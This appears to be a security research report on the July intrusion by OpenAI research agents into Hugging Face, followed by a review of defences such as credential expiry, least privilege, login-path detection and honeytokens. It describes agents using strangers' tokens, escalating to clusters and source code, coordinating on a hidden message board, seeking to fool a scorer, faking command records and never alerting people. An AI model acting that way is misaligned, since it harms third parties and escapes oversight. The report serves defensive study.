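A milder episode two months earlier is in some ways more informative, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file and couldn't find it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent searched the web for the file in several ways, then guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face. It used a Hugging Face user's token, already exposed in public, to look for the file there.

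OpenAI had given this agent internet access, so it didn't have to break out of anything. Opus 4.6 had used a colleague's GitHub token in much the same way, but the token this agent used belonged to a stranger outside the company.

On 26 May, agents in another workload found six exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The agents used the tokens to create a repository, and then to run a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. The first agent had only searched, but these agents changed things in other people's accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But the agents were already looking on Hugging Face for test material and treating exposed tokens as theirs to use, the two behaviors that mattered in July.

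OpenAI also had internal warnings. In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test obtained administrator credentials for an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Staff traced an alert on 27 June to the test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and withdrew a login that many workloads had shared. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

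### From a public dataset to the source code

On 9 July an agent noticed a Hugging Face dataset that might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tasks. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so the agent asked the other agents whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent found 14 users' tokens in a public dataset and confirmed that they allowed uploads.

The table traces the credentials from there and gives the closest ATT&CK technique for each step. Many of the logins would also count as Valid Accounts or Use Alternate Authentication Material.

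| What the agents read | What it opened | Closest ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tokens in a public dataset | Those users' accounts, including the right to upload | Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589) |
| Production credentials in a program's environment variables | Protected dataset rows and cloud storage | Credentials in Files (T1552.001) |
| Temporary credentials from the cloud metadata service | Details of one machine and its container | Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005) |
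| A secret belonging to the tool that manages access to clusters | Administrator-level access to one cluster | Container API (T1552.007) |
| Signing material for storage tokens | Private files in internal storage | Forge Web Credentials (T1606) |
| A key for the company's private network | The network that protected the source code | External Remote Services (T1133) |
| A key for the code repositories | Private source code | Data from Information Repositories (T1213) |

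The users' tokens gave no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account, but some of the agents had trouble opening one, and Hugging Face rejected some as bots. Using a stranger's token avoided this problem. OpenAI says the agents combined the exposed tokens with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, but it doesn't specify whether the next upload used one of the 14 tokens.

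Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a worker opened a dataset that an agent had built to exploit a flaw, and sent back some of its own files, including its environment variables, which held production credentials. No agent ran a command on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. By then, Wijk and colleagues found, many agents had joined in and were downloading private datasets by the same route.

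This is a real case of reading turning into access, because at this stage the flaw only let the agents read.

Once the agents could run commands, they spread to 41 workers. They collected the temporary credentials that the cloud metadata service gives each machine, and one agent then gained root on a machine that hosted the workers. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, the groups of machines that Kubernetes runs together. That secret let the agent list about 54 destinations and enter one cluster. OpenAI describes this access as both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", which presumably means that the agent could see everything in the cluster but change nothing.

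Early on 12 July, other agents started their own containers in two more clusters, and one container had access to its host machine's files. The agents had gone from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. CISA's 2024 team needed about two weeks to compromise a domain controller, although it was working slowly to stay hidden.

That morning an agent used Hugging Face's signing material to make a token that the company's internal storage service accepted. Agents later used such a token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account without using the user's password.

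A private network and a login protected the source code, and the keys to both were among the secrets stored in Kubernetes. The agents took the two keys on the evening of 11 July. A day later they connected an outside machine to the private network and then downloaded four private code repositories. One agent edited a private repository and proposed the change for merging, which set off an automatic build, but the change never reached production. The agents also collected database passwords, tokens for the company's messaging service and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

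### The size of the operation

Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives the best-known count of actions in the intrusion. In a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters of similar actions (not Kubernetes clusters). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of the actions to 11 July, the day of the first file read and the first command.

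Hugging Face recovered many of the actions in this count from the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. The count therefore starts two days before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face, and it includes work that touched only the outside machine. The true total was probably much higher, because the count averages only 25 actions for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part, which is very little for agents that ran for many hours.

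Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the recovered actions failed. A high failure rate would have hindered a human intruder, who has limited time and patience. It mattered much less here because a failed login took an agent a few seconds, and hundreds of other agents were trying something else.

### Where the agents could go no further

Narrow permissions did stop one agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 and had taken the temporary credentials of a worker's machine. Kubernetes accepted the credentials and let the agent read about that machine and the container on it, but refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

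Another agent started from the same kind of worker and got much further because it used the worker's service account, which could read the access tool's secret. There is no obvious reason for a program that previews datasets to need that secret. Least privilege worked on the credential where Hugging Face had applied it, but the agents got around that restriction by using a credential where Hugging Face had not.

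Outside Hugging Face, the agents changed some accounts and apparently only read others. They used a login found in a public archive of pasted text to store files and stolen credentials in an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI found no effect on that company beyond the one account. The agents also took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as their outside base. For the account with the 731 MB file, OpenAI reports only that the agents downloaded the file. Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the tests. It also says that the only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

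Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which checks whether a command would work without carrying it out. Carreira takes this as a sign of caution, and it may have been, but a dry run also shows what a stolen credential allows. The agents did make other changes, such as the new containers and the edited repository.

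The intrusion ended in two stages. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know which. The remaining agents still joined the private network and copied the source code. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked them out and revoked its credentials. One agent mistook the resulting errors for signs of an overloaded service and decided to wait.

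### What the flaws did and what the credentials did

The agents got in through flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software. One made a worker return its own files, and a second let the agents run commands on it. Without these flaws, the users' tokens would have given them access to those users' accounts and probably nothing else.

After that, the agents gained most of their access through credentials. If the workers had held no secret that another system would accept, the agents could still have read whatever data passed through the workers, which would have been a serious breach. But they would have needed a separate new flaw to reach each of the other targets, which were the clusters, the internal storage, the private network and the source code. These agents were good at finding flaws, so they might have found some, though it would surely have taken them longer than 13 hours.

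The software developer Willison (2026) concluded from the timeline that the best models will find an exploit if one exists. That is a fair description of how the agents got in, but it overstates how much patching would help. The agents made most of their later progress by reading secrets and presenting them to systems that worked as designed, which no patch prevents. Hugging Face's lesson, which Willison quotes, was that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive", and a service account with too many rights is a very ordinary weakness.

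The intrusion also shows why it is hard to say how much of an attack is due to credentials. The agents needed an account to make use of the flaw, and they needed the flaw to get production credentials. NotPetya combined credentials and software flaws in a similar way, but these agents also worked out for themselves what an unfamiliar secret was for.

### Credentials passed from agent to agent

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from each other. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on the package server, and from 8 to 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that found the 14 tokens posted them there. The production credentials from the worker appeared there 26 minutes after the worker returned them.

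Sharing changes the estimate of how much a careful reader matters. If each agent notices a given credential with probability *r*, and *n* agents look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

With *r* at only 5% and 50 agents, this is about 92%. Copies of one model probably tend to overlook the same things, so the real figure would be lower. Still, agents that share what they find can together catch much of what each would miss alone.

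It also means that no single agent has to meet all three conditions for turning a found secret into access. One agent can read the secret, another can reach the system that accepts it over the network, and a third can be willing to use it. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 agent that took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Going by that account, the agent had not found the credential itself.

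Later agents could also use credentials that earlier agents had stolen. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of OpenAI's package server, and used it to create a new administrator token for themselves. The same day, agents read 956 secrets from a service where OpenAI stored credentials, a very large example of what Crandell calls a watering hole.

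Some of the secrets ended up on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by a group of outside investigators, describes almost a million shortened web links in which the agents had stored pieces of their programs. The investigators decoded more than 80,000 programs and messages, some of which contained keys to Hugging Face's services. One agent had labelled the server resources and credentials it collected "LOOT". Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July. Until then, anyone who found and decoded the right links could have used the keys to log in.

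### Why they joined in, and how few refused

The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They didn't submit them, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

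The agents hoped Hugging Face would hold something that explained the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting the scorer's code or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. Two-thirds also had a general interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help, and joined hoping to find something useful to the others.

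Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Tasks that an agent could not finish as intended also contributed to the May episode and several of Anthropic's incidents.

The share of agents that took part depends heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, about 1,200 used the board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. That is at most a few percent of those launched and more than half of those on the board. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was building up, more than 90% quickly joined. This last figure is the best measure of willingness, because most of the other agents never saw an invitation. But the 533 had already gone looking for a way to cheat,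 so the figure is not a reliable estimate for agents in general.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part at all. A second found a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it that way, but kept using other stolen credentials.

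In a third case, agents found a working credential and left it alone. The outside machine held a login for sending email, and an agent considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This shows that the agents could hold back from using a working credential, and that they looked to the board for permission. In another transcript, an agent took the lack of any objection on the board as permission to try a set of cloud credentials, though the board had no authority over those credentials.

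None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only between three and six that considered reporting what they had seen. One of these considered reporting exposed credentials but concluded that reporting them wasn't its task.

OpenAI argues that its released products would behave differently. In a test it built afterwards, agents working with the instructions and software of its coding product tried to compromise outside systems less than 1% as often as before. This result is encouraging, but it is preliminary and comes from the company itself. The test also used the same hacking tasks, so it may not predict how agents behave during other work, such as the search for a protein file in which an agent used a stranger's token in May.

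### How much the investigation could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI selected the data, but Wijk's team checked it by tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had the great majority of the relevant activity. They could not question the research model. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training or the extent of the damage at Hugging Face.

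They could read only a tiny part of the material themselves. For the rest they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them but doubt that they would have noticed. The figures on motives come from this kind of analysis, and nobody checked them closely. The count of three to six agents that considered telling someone may also be too low.

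In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command in small tests of a method for deceiving the scorer. OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the published report, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning could be quoted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues say they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that they stand by their conclusions.

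### Where the accounts agree and differ

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had harvested its credentials and moved between clusters over a weekend, but not which model was responsible or who was running it. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and, while investigating, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

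OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The credentials were the first link between the two investigations, found a week after the intrusion had ended. A shared server name and the account at Organization 1 then supported the link.

The accounts agree closely on the order of events. OpenAI dates the first file read to 04:38 on 11 July and the first command to 16:07, and Wijk and colleagues give about 04:40 and 16:00. Both used OpenAI's records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources would be. Hugging Face's timeline is more independent because it also draws on the company's own logs, and it too places the secrets before the commands.

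The two accounts differ on the first step. OpenAI counts 14 valid user tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. The agent may have reported only two at first, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference to the outcome, because one token with upload permission would have been enough.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI says much the same. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think that learning how to fool the scorer mattered more to them. They are probably right, though many agents wanted both. An intruder looking for either would have taken the same credentials.

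Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts of the damage are accurate, but both make it easy to underestimate. The count of five customer datasets leaves out Hugging Face's own secrets and source code. OpenAI's report covers those and says that the agents got into Hugging Face's messaging service, but only the outside investigators reported that the agents had searched its internal Slack for information about their own test. Swarm traces also reports that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face that the data was sensitive. Hugging Face told the investigators that the programs in the links were duplicates of ones it already knew about, but it had not known about the links, which were still publicly readable more than two months after the attack.

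## Evidence on defences that make a discovered credential useless

The agents at Hugging Face kept going because the machines they reached held credentials that other systems accepted. So the strongest reply to worries about agents that read files may be that reading does little harm when no usable secret is within reach. An owner can control how many working credentials a machine holds (*s* in the branching estimate) and how many new machines each credential opens (*k*), but not how carefully an intruder reads.

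Organisations can keep a secret off the machine, make it expire, tie it to a device or a second factor, or limit what it gives access to. They can also watch for its use, which prevents nothing by itself but may end an intrusion early. Most published figures count the organisations that have adopted these defences, and far fewer count the intrusions the defences stop.

### Keeping the secret off the machine

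Windows LAPS is Microsoft's free tool for replacing shared local administrator passwords. It gives each computer a random password, changes it regularly and stores it in the network's central directory, where only authorised staff can retrieve it, according to the University of Illinois' *Active Directory, Local Administrator Password Solution*. A stolen local password then works on only one computer, and only until the next change. Microsoft lists protection against passing the hash among the benefits but gives no figures. The best evidence of an effect is still Robbins's recollection that penetration testers had to think harder once companies had such a tool.

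LAPS doesn't protect domain accounts, so it would not remove the credentials that administrators leave on other people's machines. Those credentials gave an intruder most of his reach in the network Powell mapped.

Credential Guard, another Windows feature, protects password hashes and ticket-granting tickets by moving them out of LSASS and into a separate process whose memory the rest of the operating system can't access. Microsoft lists many things it doesn't protect, including local accounts, Kerberos service tickets, the domain controller's database and anything that other software stores in its own way. Credential Guard was switched off when GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened range, so that result doesn't show how well the feature works against the best agents. It matters most when somebody runs an agent as an administrator.

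Cloud metadata services are harder to close off because legitimate programs depend on them. Amazon's newer version requires a program to get a session token before it can ask for credentials, which usually stops an outsider who has tricked a web server into asking for them. An earlier edition of *State of Cloud Security*, a study by the monitoring software company Datadog, reports that Microsoft and Google have similar protection by default. Datadog found that the share of Amazon virtual machines enforcing the newer version rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that it had reached about half by the following year.

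The newer version of the metadata service doesn't stop a program that already runs commands on the machine, as a coding agent often does. To stop an agent, the owner has to block its sandbox from reaching the service. Even then, secrets stored elsewhere remain. The security company Elastic reports that at Hugging Face, the dataset software blocked the agents' early requests for cloud metadata, and the agents turned to local files.

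Somebody has to find a password left in a script or on a forgotten web page, delete it, and change it in case a copy survives. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured the effect of removing such a secret from a mock records service. An agent running a small model stole the records in all 20 sessions when a debugging page leaked a working key, and in none of 20 when the page was gone. With so few sessions, the true success rate without the page could still be as high as 16%. The result is unsurprising because the service had only one planted weakness, but direct measurements of this kind are rare.

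### Credentials that expire

Owners seldom know where every copy of a secret is. If the secret expires, the copies in old backups, chat messages and shell histories become useless without anybody having to find them.

Many leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It puts the figure for secrets from 2025 at 77%. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that owners who don't revoke a leaked secret in the first year seldom do so later.

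Companies have made mixed progress in replacing long-lived cloud credentials. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that, among the customers it covers, the share of Amazon cloud users with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Software build systems, which often have broad rights, can instead prove their identity to the cloud on each run and receive a short-lived credential. Of the organisations that connect GitHub's build system to Amazon's cloud, 54% now use only this method, up from 37% in 2024. For Microsoft's cloud, the figure is only 5%.

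Short credential lifetimes help much less against an intruder who acts at once. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an incident at a Microsoft cloud customer in which credentials left a Kubernetes cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived. A fresh one-hour token would still have been valid for more than 58 minutes. Sharma and Sedai note that the package's request to the metadata service looked the same as a legitimate one, so defenders had little chance of cutting that time short.

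Expiry therefore protects well against an agent that finds a secret in an old file, but poorly against one that reads a running program's settings, because those have to contain a credential that is still valid.

### The four credentials that Cloudflare missed

If leaked credentials don't expire by themselves, somebody has to revoke them. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had to do this in 2023. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, by Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, reports that on 18 October the company discovered an intruder had used a token stolen from Okta, its login provider, to get into Cloudflare's Okta system. Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of credentials that had leaked, but it missed four that staff wrongly believed nobody used.

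| Credential that Cloudflare did not replace | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an outside service | Remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian system, which held its wiki and bug tracker |
| Service account for Smartsheet, an online planning tool | Administrator rights in the bug tracker |
| Service account for Bitbucket | Source code |
| Service account for an Amazon cloud environment | Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no route to customer data or the global network |

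In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe what the intruder did with the leaked credentials. He began on 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the leak. He could not get into Okta or Cloudflare's customer dashboard. The next day, he used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and the Smartsheet account to get into the wiki and the bug tracker. He searched the wiki for material about secrets and remote access, and read 202 of its 194,100 pages. He also created an ordinary-looking user account, which would have let him keep his access if Cloudflare had disabled the Smartsheet account.

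On 22 November the intruder used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to install a remote-control program on the Atlassian server. He then viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 to that server. A few of them contained encrypted secrets, which the company replaced at once.

The intruder tried to reach several other systems, including a server in a new data centre in São Paulo and the system that builds Cloudflare's software, and failed every time. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware security keys, without saying which of them stopped which attempt. Cloudflare sells products of this kind, so it has an interest in this explanation. However, CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

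Monitoring contributed less than separation did. The intruder had been inside the Atlassian system for about eight days before the first alert, at 16:00 on 23 November. He triggered it by adding the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, after earlier logins that had raised no alert. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes after the alert, and 48 minutes later they found the account he had created. His last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning.

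Cloudflare had replaced nearly all of the credentials, but this was not enough because the intruder could try every one and needed only those that still worked. After the intrusion, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials and examined 4,893 systems. If the four credentials it had first left unchanged had really been unused, staff could have deleted them in October without disrupting anything. Such opportunities seem common, since Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the program identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive.

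### Limiting where a credential works and what it opens

A cloud key normally works from anywhere on the internet. A data perimeter makes the cloud refuse a valid key unless the request comes from a trusted network or account. Datadog found data perimeters at 55% of the organisations it studied on Amazon's cloud, up from 40% in 2025. Most set them up for individual storage areas, and only 2.3% used the policies that cover many accounts, so a key may be restricted for one set of files but work from anywhere for another. A second factor similarly limits the use of a copied password, as CISA's 2022 team found, but service accounts generally can't supply one.

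These defences work best against an intruder who copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. A perimeter would probably not stop an agent that uses a found token from the owner's own computer, as Opus 4.6 did with a Slack token.

Least privilege is more useful against such an agent because it limits every request, wherever it comes from. It lowers *k*, as it did at Hugging Face when Kubernetes denied an agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets. The largest reduction is still one Dunagan and colleagues calculated with Heat-ray but did not test with a real attack.

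Many owners still give their virtual machines sensitive permissions. In 2024 Datadog found such permissions on more than 18% of Amazon's virtual machines and 33% of Google's. If one of these machines is unprotected, any program that can query its metadata service can use those permissions. Some of the machines will need them, and narrowing them further would stop their programs from working.

### Finding an intruder in the login records

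If a credential is readable, valid and powerful, the owner's remaining defence is to notice someone using it. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that looks for such use in Dropbox's login records. Flagging every login between two machines with no recent logins between them would have produced more than 24,000 alerts.

Hopper instead joins logins into paths and looks for paths where the person both switches to credentials other than their own and reaches a machine that their own credentials could not have opened. An intruder moving through a credential graph usually does both, whereas an employee doing their job should do neither.

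The records don't always show who made a login. If Alice and Bob have both recently logged in to a server, and someone then uses Bob's account to go from there to another machine, that person could be Bob or an intruder who arrived as Alice. In such cases, Hopper scores how unusual the path is compared with the previous month's paths and raises alerts only for the most suspicious, with a limit of about five a day.

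The data covered 784 million successful logins between 2,327 machines over 15 months. Ho and colleagues removed print jobs, routine automation and other logins that gave no meaningful access, which left 3.5 million logins. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in that period, so the researchers tested Hopper on one attack by the company's red team and 326 simulated attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 327 | False alarms over 13 months |
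|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 (94.5%) | 3,560 |
| Best earlier detector, set to give about as many false alarms | 156 (47.7%) | 3,556 |
| Best earlier detector, set to catch as many attacks | 309 (94.5%) | 27,927 |

Hopper missed nine attacks because of errors in the records, such as a wrong owner for a laptop, and nine because the simulated intruder kept to routes that legitimate users often took. Its false alarms averaged nine a day, which a security team can review. But over the whole period, the only genuine case among thousands of alerts was the red team's exercise. Staff may stop checking alerts closely when almost all of them are false, and at CISA's Organisation A a flood of false alarms hid real alerts.

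The 94.5% should be read with caution because Ho and colleagues counted an attack as caught if any of its logins raised an alert, even if the intruder had already reached his target. Their simulated intruders took the credentials of people who had recently logged in to each machine, and none took a password from a file. A password from a script may be easier to catch, because its owner may never have used the machine where the intruder found it. But Hopper uses only records of logins between the company's own machines, and these don't show an agent using a colleague's token on GitHub.

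Hopper also relies on least privilege, which Dropbox worked to maintain. Where most employees have wide access, an intruder may never need to switch credentials, and Hopper then has nothing to detect. Ho and colleagues designed Hopper for intruders who move by hand, not for malware that spreads by itself. An AI agent resembles both in some ways, and nobody has published a test of Hopper on one.

### Planted credentials as alarms

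A honeytoken is a fake credential that the owner plants where an intruder is likely to look. It grants no access, and the system raises an alarm when someone uses it or, in some designs, reads it. Owners can put one almost anywhere that real secrets turn up. The method assumes that honest users have no reason to use or read it.

AI agents often attack decoys. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 21 models written descriptions of systems and asked what they would attack. The models chose the planted traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study. Even when a model identified something as a trap in its reasoning, it attacked it 73% of the time. A questionnaire probably overstates how often agents would attack traps, because a wrong answer has no consequences, whereas an agent on a live network may lose its access. In live hacking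 exercises, *AgentLSD* (2026) found that three models touched a decoy or honeytoken in 39 to 57% of the runs that contained them.

Taking the bait doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely to succeed. In the same exercises, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 87% of the runs where it took the bait and 85% of those where it didn't. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate fell from 65% to 28% when it took the bait. It seems this was mostly because it kept working on the decoys for much longer.

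Ghifiardi's experiment separates detection from prevention most clearly. In a further 20 sessions, the debugging page served a planted key instead of the real one. The agent stole no records, but it had also stolen none when the page was missing. The planted key added an alarm, which let the system cut the agent off in 19 of the 20 sessions.

The alarm is useful only if someone or something responds in time. Tracebit, a company that sells honeytokens, ran 951 attacks by AI agents in an Amazon cloud environment. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% had set off an alarm before doing anything critical. The strongest models took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the alarms gave defenders about eight minutes' warning (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*). Staff at CISA's Organisation B isolated one of three workstations within eight minutes, while Cloudflare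 took 35 minutes to disable the first account. Software can respond much faster. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker's valid token stopped working within about 0.3 seconds of a login to a decoy server.

Tracebit has since tried to make decoys obstruct an agent as well as reveal it. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), seven models reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs when the environment contained only ordinary honeytokens, but in 13 of 70 when Tracebit added nine kinds of misleading material, such as false reports and time-wasting tasks. OpenAI's Astra achieved eight of those 13 successes in its ten runs, and Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. Attackers can also prepare their agents for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an agent correctly identified 97% of decoy servers when its instructions included clues,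 against 19% without them. That test used whole servers, and a single false key may show fewer signs of being a decoy.

Legitimate agents can also trigger these defences. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debugging page, used the bait key it found there instead, and lost its access. This happened once, with a small model, and a legitimate agent running another model saw the bait and left it alone. But Tracebit reports that approved coding agents also set off its alarms on customers' systems, because they read whatever they can reach.

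Tracebit's answer is to label alerts from approved agents and teach those agents to avoid its honeytokens. This reduces unwanted alerts but removes an easy way for an owner to learn whether an approved agent picks up credentials that nobody gave it.

### Identities, blocked folders and hidden secrets for agents

An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than the person it works for, and the logs show which of them did what. The owner can also cut off the agent without cutting off anyone else. In a test with several attacking agents, Ghifiardi gave each one a signed identity. The system cut off three of them between 39 and 59 seconds after they received a planted key, and the others kept their access. But a separate identity restrains an agent only while the agent uses it. If the agent uses a colleague's GitHub token, it has the colleague's rights, and the log shows the colleague's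 name. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that tokens can stay valid after the agents that used them are gone, so owners also have to close the account when the work ends.

Blocking an agent's access to folders is the easiest way to keep such tokens out of reach. It works better for SSH keys and cloud credential files than for a password in the project's settings file, which the agent may need to read to do its job. Folder rules also don't cover environment variables or the memory of other programs, where early versions of Mythos Preview found credentials. As a second layer of defence, Elastic offers a monitoring rule that reports when an AI program opens sensitive files, and advises customers to keep such rules on even for approved agents. Elastic publishes no detection rates, and nobody appears to have measured how many usable secrets a typical list of blocked folders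 puts out of reach.

A more thorough defence lets the agent use a secret without seeing it, as Anthropic's GitHub proxy does. A service on another machine checks each request and adds the credential, so the agent has no secret to copy, pass to another agent or leave in a log. An ordinary password vault, by contrast, gives the secret to any program authorised to request it.

No published test compares agents with and without a service that holds credentials for them. According to Microsoft's documentation for Credential Guard, however, hiding a credential doesn't stop malware on the same computer from using the privileges that go with it. Likewise, an agent can still delete records through a service that holds a database password and forwards every request. To prevent this, the owner has to make the service refuse deletions or, better, give it a database account that cannot delete anything.
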